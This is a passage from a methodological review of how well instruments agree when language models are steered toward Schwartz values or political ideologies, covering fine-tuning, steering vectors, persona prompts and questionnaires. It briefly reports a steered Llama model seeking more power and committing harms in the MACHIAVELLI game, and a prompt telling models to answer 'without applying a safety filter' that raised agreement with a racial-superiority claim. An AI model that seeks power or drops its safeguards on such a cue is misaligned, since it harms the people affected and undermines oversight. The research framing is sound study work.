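Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, mostly steered models away from values. They fine-tuned three open models to rate one value at a time as unimportant. Models usually rate benevolence highly already, so there is more room to lower its rating than to raise it.

They wrote 594 short descriptions of attitudes and behaviour, each tied to one of Schwartz's ten values, and had each model rate them from 1 to 6. Then they changed all the ratings for the target value to 1, kept the model's own ratings for the other nine, and trained the model to give these answers. As a control, they trained a second version on the model's own unchanged ratings. Both versions saw the same questions, and only the ratings for the target value differed, so a difference between them should come from the steering and not from extra practice with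 surveys.

The first instrument used the same kinds of question as in training, but with descriptions the models had not seen. The second used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labelled each post with a value and the verdicts that a strong or weak commitment to that value would favour. In one post about security, someone just out of debt refuses to lend a large sum to a friend in difficulty. A model trained to rate security as unimportant should become more likely to blame the person who refused. Two annotators checked 290 posts and found the labels mostly reasonable, with average scores of 4.10 out of 5 for the choice of value and 4.38 for the direction of the verdicts.

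The researchers calculated the probability of each verdict and compared the steered model with the control:

gain = Δp(low) − Δp(high) + 0.5 × Δp(third)

Here p(low) is the probability of the verdict that fits a weak commitment to the value, p(high) is the probability of the verdict that fits a strong commitment, and p(third) is the probability of the remaining verdict. Suppose steering raises the probability that the model blames the person who refused the loan from 30% to 40%, and lowers the probability that it sides with that person from 60% to 50%. The gain is 10 + 10 = 20%, although only ten percentage points have moved from one verdict to the other.

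| Model | Benevolence: ratings | Benevolence: verdicts | Power: ratings | Power: verdicts | Conformity: ratings | Conformity: verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | −2.58 | 3.5% | −1.50 | −0.9% | −2.32 | −3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.57 | 9.0% | −1.57 | 7.4% | −1.88 | −2.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | −3.53 | 14.0% | −1.86 | 5.4% | −3.13 | −3.0% |

For benevolence, the instruments agree on the direction of the shift in all three models, and each gain is statistically significant (p < 0.005). This is probably the clearest evidence that they agree on a benevolence shift, although the shift is downward. But the ratings fell by more than half of the five-point range, while the verdicts changed much less. Even Qwen3's 14% gain is equivalent to only about seven in every 100 verdicts switching to the opposite.

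For power, only Llama's gain is significant. The instruments plainly disagree on conformity, whose ratings fell in all three models while the verdicts moved slightly the wrong way. A researcher with only the survey would have reported success for conformity. In Qwen3, the conformity rating fell by almost as much as the benevolence rating.

The size of the change in ratings is also a poor guide to the change in verdicts. Among the seven values with enough posts, the correlations between the two, calculated from the published tables, are 0.30 for Falcon3, 0.36 for Llama and 0.01 for Qwen3. With only seven values, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. In Qwen3, achievement and security had verdict gains of 40% and 61%, although their ratings fell by less than those of benevolence. Some of this mismatch may come from the posts, since a verdict changes more easily when the conflict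 is closely balanced.

#### The wording of the training examples

Nie and colleagues suspected that the descriptions caused the problem with conformity. About 75% contained words such as "follow", "obey" or "rules", and only 20% contained words for taking action, such as "choose" or "support". They had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity descriptions in more active terms while keeping the same value, and the gains became positive in all three models, ranging from 2.0% to 3.6%.

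They also did the reverse for benevolence, replacing descriptions of action with ones about restraint or maintaining a state. The gain fell from 3.5% to −0.6% in Falcon3, from 9.0% to 1.3% in Llama and from 14.0% to 10.4% in Qwen3. So whether training against benevolence affects verdicts depends partly on how the training examples express it. But the rewriting may have changed more than the style. Helping a friend and keeping up a friendship are both benevolent, but the first is probably closer to what people argue about on the forum.

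#### Raising a value instead of lowering it

Nie and colleagues also trained models to rate the target value 6. Averaged over all the values, the verdicts moved in the intended direction by 0.6% for Falcon3, 3.6% for Llama and 2.1% for Qwen3, compared with 5.0%, 10.5% and 18.3% when values were trained down. The researchers think the models' high initial ratings are one likely reason for the smaller shifts. Even if the instruments agree well when benevolence falls, they may not agree when it rises, and most steering studies try to raise it.

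They also tried steering vectors, using descriptions that affirm or oppose a value. They chose the layer where a vector lowered the survey responses most, but the average gain on the forum posts never exceeded 1.2%, and for two models it was slightly negative with one version of the method. This contrasts with the effect Han and colleagues found on advice. The results may differ because Han and colleagues extracted their vectors from long replies to real queries, while the less successful vectors came from short survey statements. Nobody has tested this directly, and the studies also differ in steering direction and in how they scored the scenarios.

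#### The game again

Nie and colleagues also ran MACHIAVELLI on the models they had trained against achievement or power. Training against achievement reduced both violations and the game score in all three models. The score fell by between 3.1 and 9.6, which makes sense because the game's instructions tell the player to complete achievements and collect points. This supports the doubt about the benevolence vectors, since a model can commit fewer violations just by pursuing the game's goals less effectively.

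The results for power were less consistent:

| Model | Survey ratings | Forum verdicts | Power score in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | Fell | No significant change | −1.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fell | Moved as intended | +5.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | Fell | No significant change | 0.00 |

No model changed as intended on all three instruments, with the possible exception of Qwen3. It qualifies only if its verdicts count despite a p-value of 0.10, and its power score in the game did not change. The most striking case is Llama, which rated power lower and gave the expected verdicts but sought more power in the game. The researchers point out that their descriptions of power are mostly about legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, while the game records power-seeking and harm. The disagreement may therefore reflect different meanings of "power" as much as whether the training worked. They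 did not test benevolence in the game.

### Do value prompts reproduce human patterns?

*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) used more questionnaires than any other steering study. They prompted seven models with each of the ten values in turn and gave them the PVQ-40 and five questionnaires about behaviour and personality, repeating every prompt 100 times. For benevolence, they asked the model to imagine being a person who greatly values it. They defined it as concern for people one often deals with and added "being helpful, honest, forgiving, loyal, and responsible", which are the five benevolence items of the SVS.

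To score the models, the researchers mixed the answers from the different prompts into a simulated population. In one version, 53% of the answers came from models without a value prompt, because research suggests that about this share of people have no dominant value. The researchers calculated how each value correlated with each behaviour in the simulated population, then correlated these correlations with those from studies of people. A score of 1 would mean the two patterns match perfectly.

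| Questionnaire | What the model has to do | Average match with people |
|---|---|---|
| Paired Charity Game | Keep a sum of money, or give it to a partner and trigger a donation to charity | 0.78 |
| Everyday Behavior Questionnaire | Report how often it did 85 things in the past year | 0.73 |
| Big Five Inventory-2 | Rate 60 statements about its personality | 0.64 |
| Donation causes | Rate how likely it is to donate to nine kinds of cause | 0.45 |
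| Prosocialness Scale | Rate how true 16 statements about helping and sharing are of it | 0.39 |

These fairly high numbers don't show how well two instruments agree about a benevolence prompt. Suppose benevolence correlates with three behaviours at 0.30, 0.10 and −0.10 in people, and at 0.90, 0.30 and −0.30 in a model. The match is 1, even though the correlations are three times as large in the model as in people. Like the index for Campbell and Fiske's fourth criterion, the match is also unaffected by anything that raises all the correlations equally, such as a general tendency to give high ratings.

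The correlations behind the match would be more useful. If the PVQ benevolence score and the Prosocialness Scale score rose together under the benevolence prompt and fell together under the power prompt, that would be direct evidence that the two instruments agree. Yehudai and colleagues must have calculated this correlation to compare it with the human one, but their results tables give only the match for each questionnaire as a whole.

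The type of questionnaire is a further limitation. Apart from the charity game, all five ask the model to describe itself or say what it would probably do. The charity game is a single choice, and it is hypothetical because the model has no money to lose. The everyday behaviour questionnaire asks what the respondent did in the past year. A language model did none of these things, so its answers can only come from the prompt and from what it has learned about people. Such answers are enough to simulate a survey, which was the researchers' aim, but they are weak evidence of whether the same prompt would change the model's advice to Emily.

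Some of the matches are also less certain than their p-values suggest. The Prosocialness Scale produces one score, so its match is based on only ten correlations, one for each value. With ten pairs of numbers, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, and no model reaches that. The researchers still report a significant match for six of the seven models, because they tested the average of 100 resamples from their simulated data against zero. That test can show that the average is stable across resamples of the model's answers, but not that ten values are enough to establish the pattern. The human data for the charity game came from only 46 students.

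A further experiment replaced the value prompt with a PVQ that a value-prompted model had already filled in, then gave each model the other questionnaires. The average match fell from 0.59 to 0.42, but the models varied widely. GPT-OSS-120B did about as well with the completed PVQ as with the prompt (0.68 and 0.66), while Qwen3-235B dropped from 0.56 to 0.17. For some models, then, a completed PVQ is enough to produce a human-like pattern of answers on the other questionnaires, which is at least compatible with agreement between them and the PVQ.

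### When the PVQ is the only instrument

In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz’s Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince provide a useful comparison because they tested one instrument, the PVQ-RR, thoroughly. They gave GPT-4o-mini a persona for each of the ten values, described by three trait words, and a reverse persona described by words with the opposite meaning. Each persona answered the PVQ-RR 300 times. Every persona scored higher on its own value than a "neutral individual" did, and every reverse persona scored lower.

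| Scale | t for the persona | t for the reverse persona |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence: caring | 54.7 | −86.0 |
| Benevolence: dependability | 35.1 | −102.9 |
| Power: dominance | 114.0 | −41.2 |
| Power: resources | 123.0 | −33.4 |

A t-value measures how clearly two averages differ, and anything beyond about 3.1 was significant here. It also increases with the number of runs and the consistency of the answers, so with 300 runs per condition, even a modest shift could have a very large t-value. Still, the table fits the model's usual starting scores, since benevolence changes more clearly downward and power more clearly upward. With an ordinary prompt and no value persona, the same model averaged 4.61 and 4.88 on the two benevolence scales, where the maximum appears to be 5, and about 1 on the two power scales.

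The way a model receives the questionnaire also affects how consistent its answers look. When GPT-4o-mini answered all 57 items in one reply, Cronbach's alpha for the caring items was 0.75. It was 0.39 in random order and 0.08 when each item came in a separate conversation. A low figure is expected with separate conversations, because an unusually high answer in one can't affect the next, so nothing makes the answers to related items vary together from run to run. The 0.75 therefore partly measures how well the model keeps its answers consistent within a single reply. Hyland and colleagues used the single-reply format for their personas, which may have made the personas look more coherent than they would across separate conversations.

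Whether steering appears to have worked can also depend on the baseline. The reverse security persona scored lower than the neutral model on personal security, as intended. But it still scored higher than the typical person after the researchers had centred the scores, so a comparison with people would suggest that the steering had failed.

These results show that persona prompts can reliably change PVQ-RR answers in one model, but not that other instruments would detect the same change. Hyland and colleagues say that future studies should test whether the profiles persist in games or more realistic agent tasks. The conformity and power experiments are a reason to run such tests, because in both cases the ratings changed greatly and reliably while other measures changed little or not at all.

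### The missing instruments

The SVS appears to have only one relevant result. Didenko and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Zhang and Han in which a persona vector correlated at 0.67 with differences between SVS scores. This is fairly strong, with about 45% shared variation. But it relates a direction in the model's activations to only one questionnaire, so it doesn't show whether a shift on the SVS would match a shift on the PVQ or in a set of dilemmas.

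The SVS would also be a weak test of some existing prompts. The benevolence prompt that Yehudai and colleagues used names five qualities, and on the SVS the model would only have to rate the importance of those same five. Hyland and colleagues also took many of their trait words from Schwartz's list. A high SVS score after such a prompt would mostly confirm that the model had read the prompt. The SVS would be more informative after steering with a vector, or after fine-tuning on examples that avoid these words.

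No published study appears to have given a best-worst value survey to a steered model. Rozen and colleagues came closest, taking the phrases for their prompts from a best-worst scale but scoring the results with the PVQ. Best-worst scaling could help with the PVQ's ceiling. If a model rates benevolence and universalism at 6 both before and after steering, the PVQ scores don't change. A best-worst task would make the model choose between the two values, so it could show whether benevolence had moved ahead.

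The comparisons on a shared target therefore nearly all pair some kind of rating scale with some kind of scenario:

| Pair of instruments | Who steered toward the same target and used both | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| PVQ and free-text dilemmas | Han and colleagues | Both rose on average over ten values |
| PVQ and Value Portrait | Han and colleagues | Both rose on average over ten values |
| PVQ and MACHIAVELLI | Han and colleagues, for benevolence and power | The game scores moved in the expected direction for both values |
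| Survey ratings and forum verdicts | Nie and colleagues | Agreement on benevolence in all three models, disagreement on conformity in all three |
| Survey ratings and MACHIAVELLI | Nie and colleagues, for achievement and power | Agreement on achievement, mixed results for power |
| PVQ and the charity game | Yehudai and colleagues | A similar pattern to people's, but no direct comparison of shifts |
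| PVQ and SVS | None known | |
| PVQ and best-worst scaling | None known | |
| SVS and best-worst scaling | None known | |
| SVS and scenarios | None known | |
| Best-worst scaling and scenarios | None known | |

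## Did the steering move the intended value or something broader?

Most of these comparisons check whether two instruments both show more benevolence after steering. Both could do so for a reason that has little to do with benevolence. For example, a vector might make a model talk more about right and wrong, whatever the topic. The model would then rate the PVQ's portraits of kind people higher, and its advice about Jake's overtime would mention care and duty more often. The questionnaire and the judge would both show higher benevolence, but they might also show higher universalism and conformity, which a comparison of benevolence scores alone would miss.

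Campbell and Fiske's discriminant criteria could show whether the steering moved the intended value or something broader, but they need many configurations. With a single vector, researchers usually compare the steered model with the unsteered one, or with one steered with a random vector. Neither comparison answers the question, because a vector for general moral talk would also score higher than both baselines.

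### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, propose a stricter comparison, with a vector built the same way for a competing target. They use two ethical theories as targets. In Kantian deontology, whether an act is right depends on the principle behind it, while in act utilitarianism it depends on how much the act improves people's lives overall. The theories often recommend the same act for different reasons. Both might tell someone not to deceive a friend, the Kantian theory because deception treats the friend merely as a means and the utilitarian theory because the lie would reduce total welfare. Xu and Sun therefore scored the reasons in a reply and ignored its verdict.

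They gave three open models moral dilemmas with a neutral instruction to make a decision and explain it briefly. They then repeated the dilemmas with an instruction that defined one of the theories and told the model to apply it. The vector for that theory was the average difference in activations between the two instructions. Two other ways of calculating the vector gave nearly the same direction.

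Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every reply for both theories. It awarded up to two points each for the standard the reply used, how the reply applied that standard to the situation, and how well this supported the conclusion. Mentioning Kant did not earn points by itself. Dividing the total by six gives a score from 0 to 1.

Two quantities summarize the results. Selectivity is how much further a prompt or vector moves the target's score than the competitor's:

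selectivity = change in target score − change in competitor score

Specificity compares the two vectors on one theory's score:

specificity(K) = K score with the K vector − K score with the U vector

In one dilemma, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. OLMo-3-7B's unsteered reply scored 0.83 for both Kantian deontology and utilitarianism. When the prompt asked for Kantian deontology, the Kantian score rose to 1.00 and the utilitarian score fell to 0. The prompt's selectivity, which is the change in the Kantian score minus the change in the utilitarian score, was (1.00 − 0.83) − (0 − 0.83) = 1.00. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors both produced almost the same text as the unsteered model and left both scores at 0.83, so their selectivity was zero.

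The competing vector is a better control than a random one because any general effect of asking for a theory should be similar for both vectors, and so cancel out. The cancellation is imperfect if one vector is stronger overall. Let β be a vector's specific effect on its own theory's score, λ its general strength, and γ how strongly a score responds to the general effect. Then

specificity(K) = β_K + (λ_K − λ_U)γ_K

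specificity(U) = β_U − (λ_K − λ_U)γ_U

Suppose neither vector has a specific effect, their strengths are 1 and 0.8, and the sensitivities are 0.20 and 0.15. The two specificities are then 0.04 and −0.03, although both should be zero. Their average is only 0.005, which is why Xu and Sun report the average.

They treated differences below 1/12 (about 0.083), or half a point on the judge's six-point scale, as too small to matter. An ordinary significance test can't show that a difference is negligible, because it may miss a real difference when there is too little data. An equivalence test instead requires the upper confidence bound to be below the margin. An average specificity of 0.03 with an upper bound of 0.05 would pass, while 0.03 with an upper bound of 0.12 would leave the question open.

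### Two theories and two tones

Xu and Sun ran the same test on an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, to check that it could detect a specific vector at all. The figures are averages over the two targets, from eight situations they had not used to build the vectors:

| Model | Prompts for a theory | Theory vectors, main experiment | Theory vectors, high strength | Prompts for a tone | Tone vectors, high strength |
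|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

Prompts clearly separated the theories. In the main experiment, the vectors fell below the margin in every model and at both positive strengths, however they were calculated. Xu and Sun then tested the main type of vector on 24 more situations, and its average specificity across all 32 was between 0.001 and 0.021.

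However, the vectors in the main experiment had little effect. None passed Xu and Sun's own test for a useful gain on the new situations, and two vectors with almost no effect are bound to look alike. The results at high strength, where the vectors were twice as long as the average change the instruction itself makes in the activations, are more informative. Vectors for either theory moved both scores in the same direction, while each tone vector moved replies toward its own tone.

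At this strength, the equivalence test was inconclusive for the theory vectors in Llama and Qwen. In OLMo, the difference between them exceeded the margin, but only because both lowered the utilitarian score and the Kantian vector lowered it more. The quality of OLMo's replies also fell outside Xu and Sun's limits. The title's claim that the theory vectors are interchangeable is well supported for weak steering. For strong steering, the results show that these vectors are much less specific than prompts and less specific than the tone vectors.

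The vectors themselves help explain the difference. Any two vectors can be written as a shared part s plus or minus a specific part d:

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

If two vectors are equally long and have cosine similarity c, the part specific to each is (1 − c)/2 of its squared length. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors had cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.90, so their specific share was only 5–8%. The two tone vectors had similarities between 0.2 and 0.5, so their specific share was 25–40%.

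The shared part seems to be mostly a request to apply some ethical theory. It was closer to the effect of an instruction to apply an ethical framework, without naming one, than to that of an unrelated paragraph of similar length. Vectors for three other ethical theories also shared it. Steering with d alone partly solves the problem. At higher strengths that still kept the replies coherent, it achieved 25% to 40% of the selectivity of prompts.

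These results come from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models might separate the theories better. The judging is another weak point, partly because no people scored the replies. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, put the vectors it scored on the same side of the margin as the first judge did, but the two judges' Kantian scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34. Their utilitarian scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.68.

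At the lower strength, the two vectors produced word-for-word identical replies in about a fifth of the comparisons in Llama and OLMo. Nearly all of these replies differed from the unsteered reply, so both vectors had changed the text in the same way. This evidence doesn't depend on the judges, but the results for the other four fifths of the comparisons do.

### Do value vectors follow Schwartz's circle?

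Testing one competing value at a time leaves out most of what Schwartz's theory predicts. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) built vectors for twenty values and compared all of them with Schwartz's circle. The twenty were the nineteen narrower values plus "universalism: objectivity", the pursuit of truth and an unbiased view. Each of the 26,428 examples in their dataset has a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer meant to be neutral about it.

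They first subtracted the average of all twenty vectors from each vector, then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair. If the values are evenly spaced, neighbours are 18° apart, and the theory predicts a similarity of

cos(18° × number of steps between them)

Benevolence-caring should have a similarity of 0.95 with universalism-concern, one step away, and −1 with power-dominance, ten steps away. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual similarities over all 190 pairs of values.

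They tested seven steering methods. Four derive the vector from differences between the activations for the two kinds of answer. The other three search for a change that makes the model prefer the answer expressing the value, whatever that change may be. The target gain is the increase, in percentage points, in how often the model picks that answer over the neutral one:

| Method | How it works | Target gain, Qwen3.5-9B | Match with the circle | Target gain, Llama-3.1-8B | Match with the circle |
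|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | Adds the average difference in activations | 11.7 | 0.46 | 17.6 | 0.50 |
| SAS | Uses the difference in separate, more interpretable features | 10.0 | 0.51 | 19.9 | 0.42 |
| SphericalSteer | Rotates activations toward the average difference | 9.4 | 0.40 | 17.6 | 0.49 |
| ODESteer | Moves activations step by step toward those for the value | 9.7 | 0.27 | 6.6 | 0.31 |
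| OPT | Optimizes the vector to make the preferred answer likelier | 9.6 | 0.11 | 6.0 | −0.05 |
| BiPO | Trains the vector on pairs of better and worse answers | 8.9 | 0.12 | 6.3 | 0.11 |
| COLD-Steer | Imitates the effect of one training step | 5.5 | 0.03 | 7.5 | −0.04 |

On Qwen, SAS and OPT had almost the same success on the target, but only the SAS vectors followed the circle. Measuring only the target value would not have shown this difference. On Llama, the claim of similar success is weaker because three of the methods that use activation differences gained more than twice as much as the methods that optimize answers. ODESteer is the fairest comparison there because its gain was close to those of OPT and BiPO, and it matched the circle clearly better than they did.

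Even the best match, a correlation of 0.51, is moderate and leaves much of the ordering unexplained. The published p-value, below 10⁻¹³, also overstates the certainty because it treats the 190 pairs as independent when they come from only twenty vectors. Part of the match may come from the dataset, in which one argument can carry several value labels. If many arguments are labelled with both benevolence and universalism, the two vectors will be similar for that reason alone. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured examples with a single label, the correlation for SAS on Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31, while the correlations for methods that optimize answers stayed near zero. The gap between the two groups of methods also remained with new examples and paraphrased text.

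Instruction tuning weakened the match in the same Qwen model. SAS fell from 0.51 to 0.33, CAA from 0.46 to 0.24 and SphericalSteer from 0.40 to 0.20. The match for the model's unsteered activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.13. A method that produces well-organized vectors in a base model may therefore do so less reliably in an instruction-tuned model, which is the kind that most steering studies and most people use.

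### What happened to the other values?

Because the similarity of two vectors doesn't show how either one changes a model's answers, Abootorabi and colleagues steered toward each value and measured the change in accuracy on the other nineteen. This gave 380 results per method and model. To correct for vectors that are strong in general and values that are easy to raise, they subtracted the average effect of each vector and the average change in each measured value.

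To compare the results with the circle, they grouped the pairs of values by distance and averaged the corrected effects in each group. They report a score that is 1 if the average effect declines at every step from neighbours to opposites:

| Model | Four methods that use activation differences | Three methods that optimize answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.33 to 0.83 | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.43 to 0.99 | All negative |

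The first group of methods thus affected other values in roughly the order that Schwartz's theory predicts. With the second group, effects on Qwen were nearly unrelated to distance from the intended value, and effects on Llama tended to be larger for more distant values. The score ignores the size of the effects, but the first group also did better on a second measure that includes it.

Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that good steering raises compatible values and suppresses opposing ones. The corrected figures support a weaker claim, because they can make a value look suppressed when it rose. Suppose a benevolence vector raises universalism by 12 points, self-direction by 8 and power by 4. If the average rise is 8, and the correction for how easily each value rises makes no difference, the corrected effects are +4, 0 and −4. The effect on power is negative even though the model chose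 power answers more often after steering.

The correction removes the kind of general shift that Xu and Sun were looking for. It is a reasonable way to study the pattern among values, but it can't rule out a large shift shared across them. Such a shift is plausible because most of the neutral answers object to a proposal that the value-based answer supports, so a vector that made the model readier to support proposals could raise its score on many values at once. Publishing the uncorrected averages next to the corrected ones would show how much of the gain on each target value was shared with the other values.

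It is also uncertain how well the geometry of the vectors predicts their effects. Across the 14 combinations of method and model, the match with the circle correlated at 0.84 with the measure that includes effect size. The plain target gain correlated with it at 0.78, a negligible difference with only 14 observations. The difference was larger, 0.18, for a measure based on Schwartz's broader groups of values. The transfer results come from base models, so it is unknown whether the weaker geometry after instruction tuning makes effects on other values less predictable.

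### Should a model follow the human circle?

Scoring a vector against Schwartz's circle assumes that a model's values relate to each other as people's do. In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the causal relations among values in language models still differ significantly from those in humans, even after alignment training. They also used the models' own structure to guide steering and report fewer unexpected side effects. If they are right, a vector could match the circle poorly because it reflects how that model relates values.

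This makes a low score ambiguous when there is only one method, though it doesn't easily explain the differences between methods, since all seven steered the same models. Even a perfectly organized set of vectors would probably not score 1, because the equal 18° steps are a simplification and human questionnaire data only approximately form a circle.

The competing-target test needs fewer assumptions because it requires two targets that a judge can score in the same reply, but not a theory of how all the other values are arranged. The theory is still useful for choosing the competing target.

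### Control values for benevolence

Research on people suggests using three kinds of values as controls. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009), in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, found that increasing the importance of one set of values also raised compatible values, lowered opposing ones and left those a quarter of the way round the circle unchanged. In another experiment, they primed values, bringing them to mind without trying to change them. Achievement priming made people more successful at a puzzle and less helpful to the experimenter, and benevolence priming had the opposite effects. Other researchers have failed to replicate several well-known priming effects, so the experiment on changing values is probably the safer guide.

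For benevolence, universalism can again serve as the neighbour and power as the opposite. An invented example shows why researchers need both. They build three vectors in the same way, and a judge scores every reply for all three values on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Steering | Benevolence score | Universalism score | Power score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Benevolence vector | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
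| Universalism vector | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Power vector | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The benevolence vector does well against power, with specificities of 0.70 − 0.42 = 0.28 for benevolence and 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30 for power, an average of 0.29. Against universalism, the specificities are 0.70 − 0.66 and 0.62 − 0.58, so the average is only 0.04, about half of Xu and Sun's margin. The vector apparently strengthens concern for others in general, which a researcher who used only power as a control would have missed.

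If the power vector raised benevolence scores as much as the benevolence vector did, the shared effect couldn't be concern for others. It might be more talk about values of any kind, or more emphatic advice. Self-direction is a useful third control because more talk about values in general should raise its score too, whereas a specific benevolence vector should leave it about the same.

The test for the neighbouring value should also be less strict than Xu and Sun's. To check that the judge can tell two theories apart, they require a prompt for one theory to lower the other's score. A benevolence prompt could reasonably raise universalism, so here it should be enough that the prompt raises benevolence clearly more than universalism. How far prompts separate the two values would then indicate how much separation to expect from a steering vector.

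*Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) describes the spillover another way, dividing the average shift in a non-target value by the gain on the target. In the example, universalism rises by 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.9 points for every point gained in benevolence, and power falls by 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. This ratio can be compared across instruments if each one measures all the values on a single scale. It becomes unstable when the target gain is close to zero.

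Chen and Shen's main measure is less suitable here because it is based on how strongly shifts in different values correlate across scenarios. It could therefore miss a vector that raised every value by about the same amount everywhere. It also penalizes expected movement, such as benevolence rising with universalism. When they prompted four models, they found that similar gains in the target value could come with different amounts of this joint movement. But the amounts ranged only from 0.09 to 0.15, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02, and many of the differences are small.

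The scenarios have to allow responses based on the control values to differ from responses based on benevolence. In the dilemma about Jake, the model might oppose the overtime out of benevolence, because Jake is having trouble at home, or out of universalism, because no employee should have to give up family time for a deadline. A forced choice would record the same answer in both cases. A judge of free text could distinguish the reasons, as Xu and Sun's judge was meant to. A forced-choice dilemma would have to set the two values against each other. For example, Emily might be able to give only one person time off, either Jake or a contractor she has never met who needs it more.

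When Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) steered models toward two opposing values at once in *VALUEFLOW*, one value often dominated, as conformity did over hedonism. A benevolence vector might therefore lower power more than a power vector lowers benevolence. Researchers should report specificity for each value as well as the average, because the average alone would hide such an imbalance.

The ceiling effect that Han and colleagues suspected for benevolence can also make a good vector look unspecific. If the unsteered benevolence score is already 0.95, the benevolence and universalism vectors might both raise it to 1.00, and the specificity for benevolence would be zero no matter how different the vectors are. Steering both values downward as well would leave more room for a difference to appear.

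## Do the instruments agree when a model is steered toward an ideology?

Most studies of value steering can rely on Schwartz's circle, but studies of ideological steering have no comparable theory. One instrument places a model on an economic and a social axis, another compares its votes with those of American legislators, and a third uses judges to decide whether its replies sound liberal. A model steered to the right could shift on one instrument and not another simply because they define "right" differently.

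Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, 2025) define a model's ideology as a fairly stable pattern in the positions it expresses when researchers question it repeatedly. They add that the pattern depends on the model's role at the time, such as voter or judge. Under this definition, two instruments can disagree about a model without either being wrong.

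### What political questionnaires measure

The most common instrument is the Political Compass Test. It has 62 propositions on subjects from globalisation to religion, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Scores run from −10 to 10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian).

The test's scoring rule is not public. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a model to the resulting scores. It found that 18 propositions count toward the economic score, 43 toward the social score and one toward neither. Agreeing moves the social score in one direction on 31 of the 43 propositions and in the other direction on 12. A model that becomes more likely to agree with every proposition will therefore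 appear to have changed its politics.

This happened in one of the study's own conditions, in which a note before the questions told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". The note names no ideology, but when models wrote a reply before choosing an option, it moved the social score toward authoritarianism in all 12 model variants, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. On a four-step scale, agreement rose by an average of 1.32 steps for a claim of racial superiority and 1.20 for a proposition about astrology. The astrology result suggests that the models had become more agreeable rather than more authoritarian.

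### Seven models and twelve framings

Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, used a similar questionnaire with 70 items, each with five answer options including a neutral one, and scored the results on four axes from 0 to 100. Their main results use the economic axis, where 100 is fully left, and the society axis, where 0 is fully traditional and 100 is fully progressive. They tested seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3.

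The steering used system prompts of 70 to 250 words that described an ideology in the second person ("You believe..."). There were four directions: economic left, economic right, social libertarian and social authoritarian. Each had a moderate, a stronger and an extreme version, for twelve framings in total. With an unsteered baseline and ten repetitions, this produced 63,700 answers.

The framing explained about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in society scores, while differences between models explained less than 3% of either. These shares depend heavily on the design, because the researchers chose framings that span the whole political range. Bućan and colleagues mention an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues that kept the role fixed and varied the wording of the instrument, and in that audit the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variation.

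The shift in scores is too large to be noise. The four extreme framings moved DeepSeek-Chat v3.1's scores by an average of 37.8 points, while a prompt of similar length with no ideological content moved them by 3.9 points.

However, part of the movement may come from models giving fewer neutral answers. They chose the neutral answer 37.9% of the time without steering, but only 1.9% of the time with the extreme left framing. The rate without steering ranged from 6.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 81.6% for Qwen3.6 Max Preview. A model that mostly answers "neutral" starts near the middle of every axis, so its score will move once it starts picking sides. The Political Compass Test would force the same model to pick sides even before steering, so the two questionnaires could record different shifts even if the steered answers were identical.

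### Distance moved and distance left

Bućan and colleagues measure success in two ways. Displacement is how far a model moved from its unsteered position, and proximity is how far it still was from the extreme that the framing aimed for:

displacement = √((economic shift)² + (society shift)²)

proximity = |final score − target score|

A lower proximity figure means a closer approach. The average displacement over the twelve framings, which the paper calls dispersion, ranged from 24.0 for DeepSeek to 33.3 for Kimi K2.

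These measures can rank models differently. Suppose a prompt steers two models toward the economic left, their society scores stay put, and the target is 100. The numbers are invented:

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Distance moved | Distance left | Share of the available room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 95 | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| B | 50 | 85 | 35 | 15 | 70% |

Model B appears far easier to steer when measured by displacement, but model A appears easier when measured by proximity. Dividing the distance each model moved by the room it had to move, as with the PVQ's ceiling, shows that they responded about equally.

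In the actual study, the reversal concerned directions and not models. These are the averages over all seven models for the extreme framings:

| Framing | Distance moved | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Social libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |
| Social authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |

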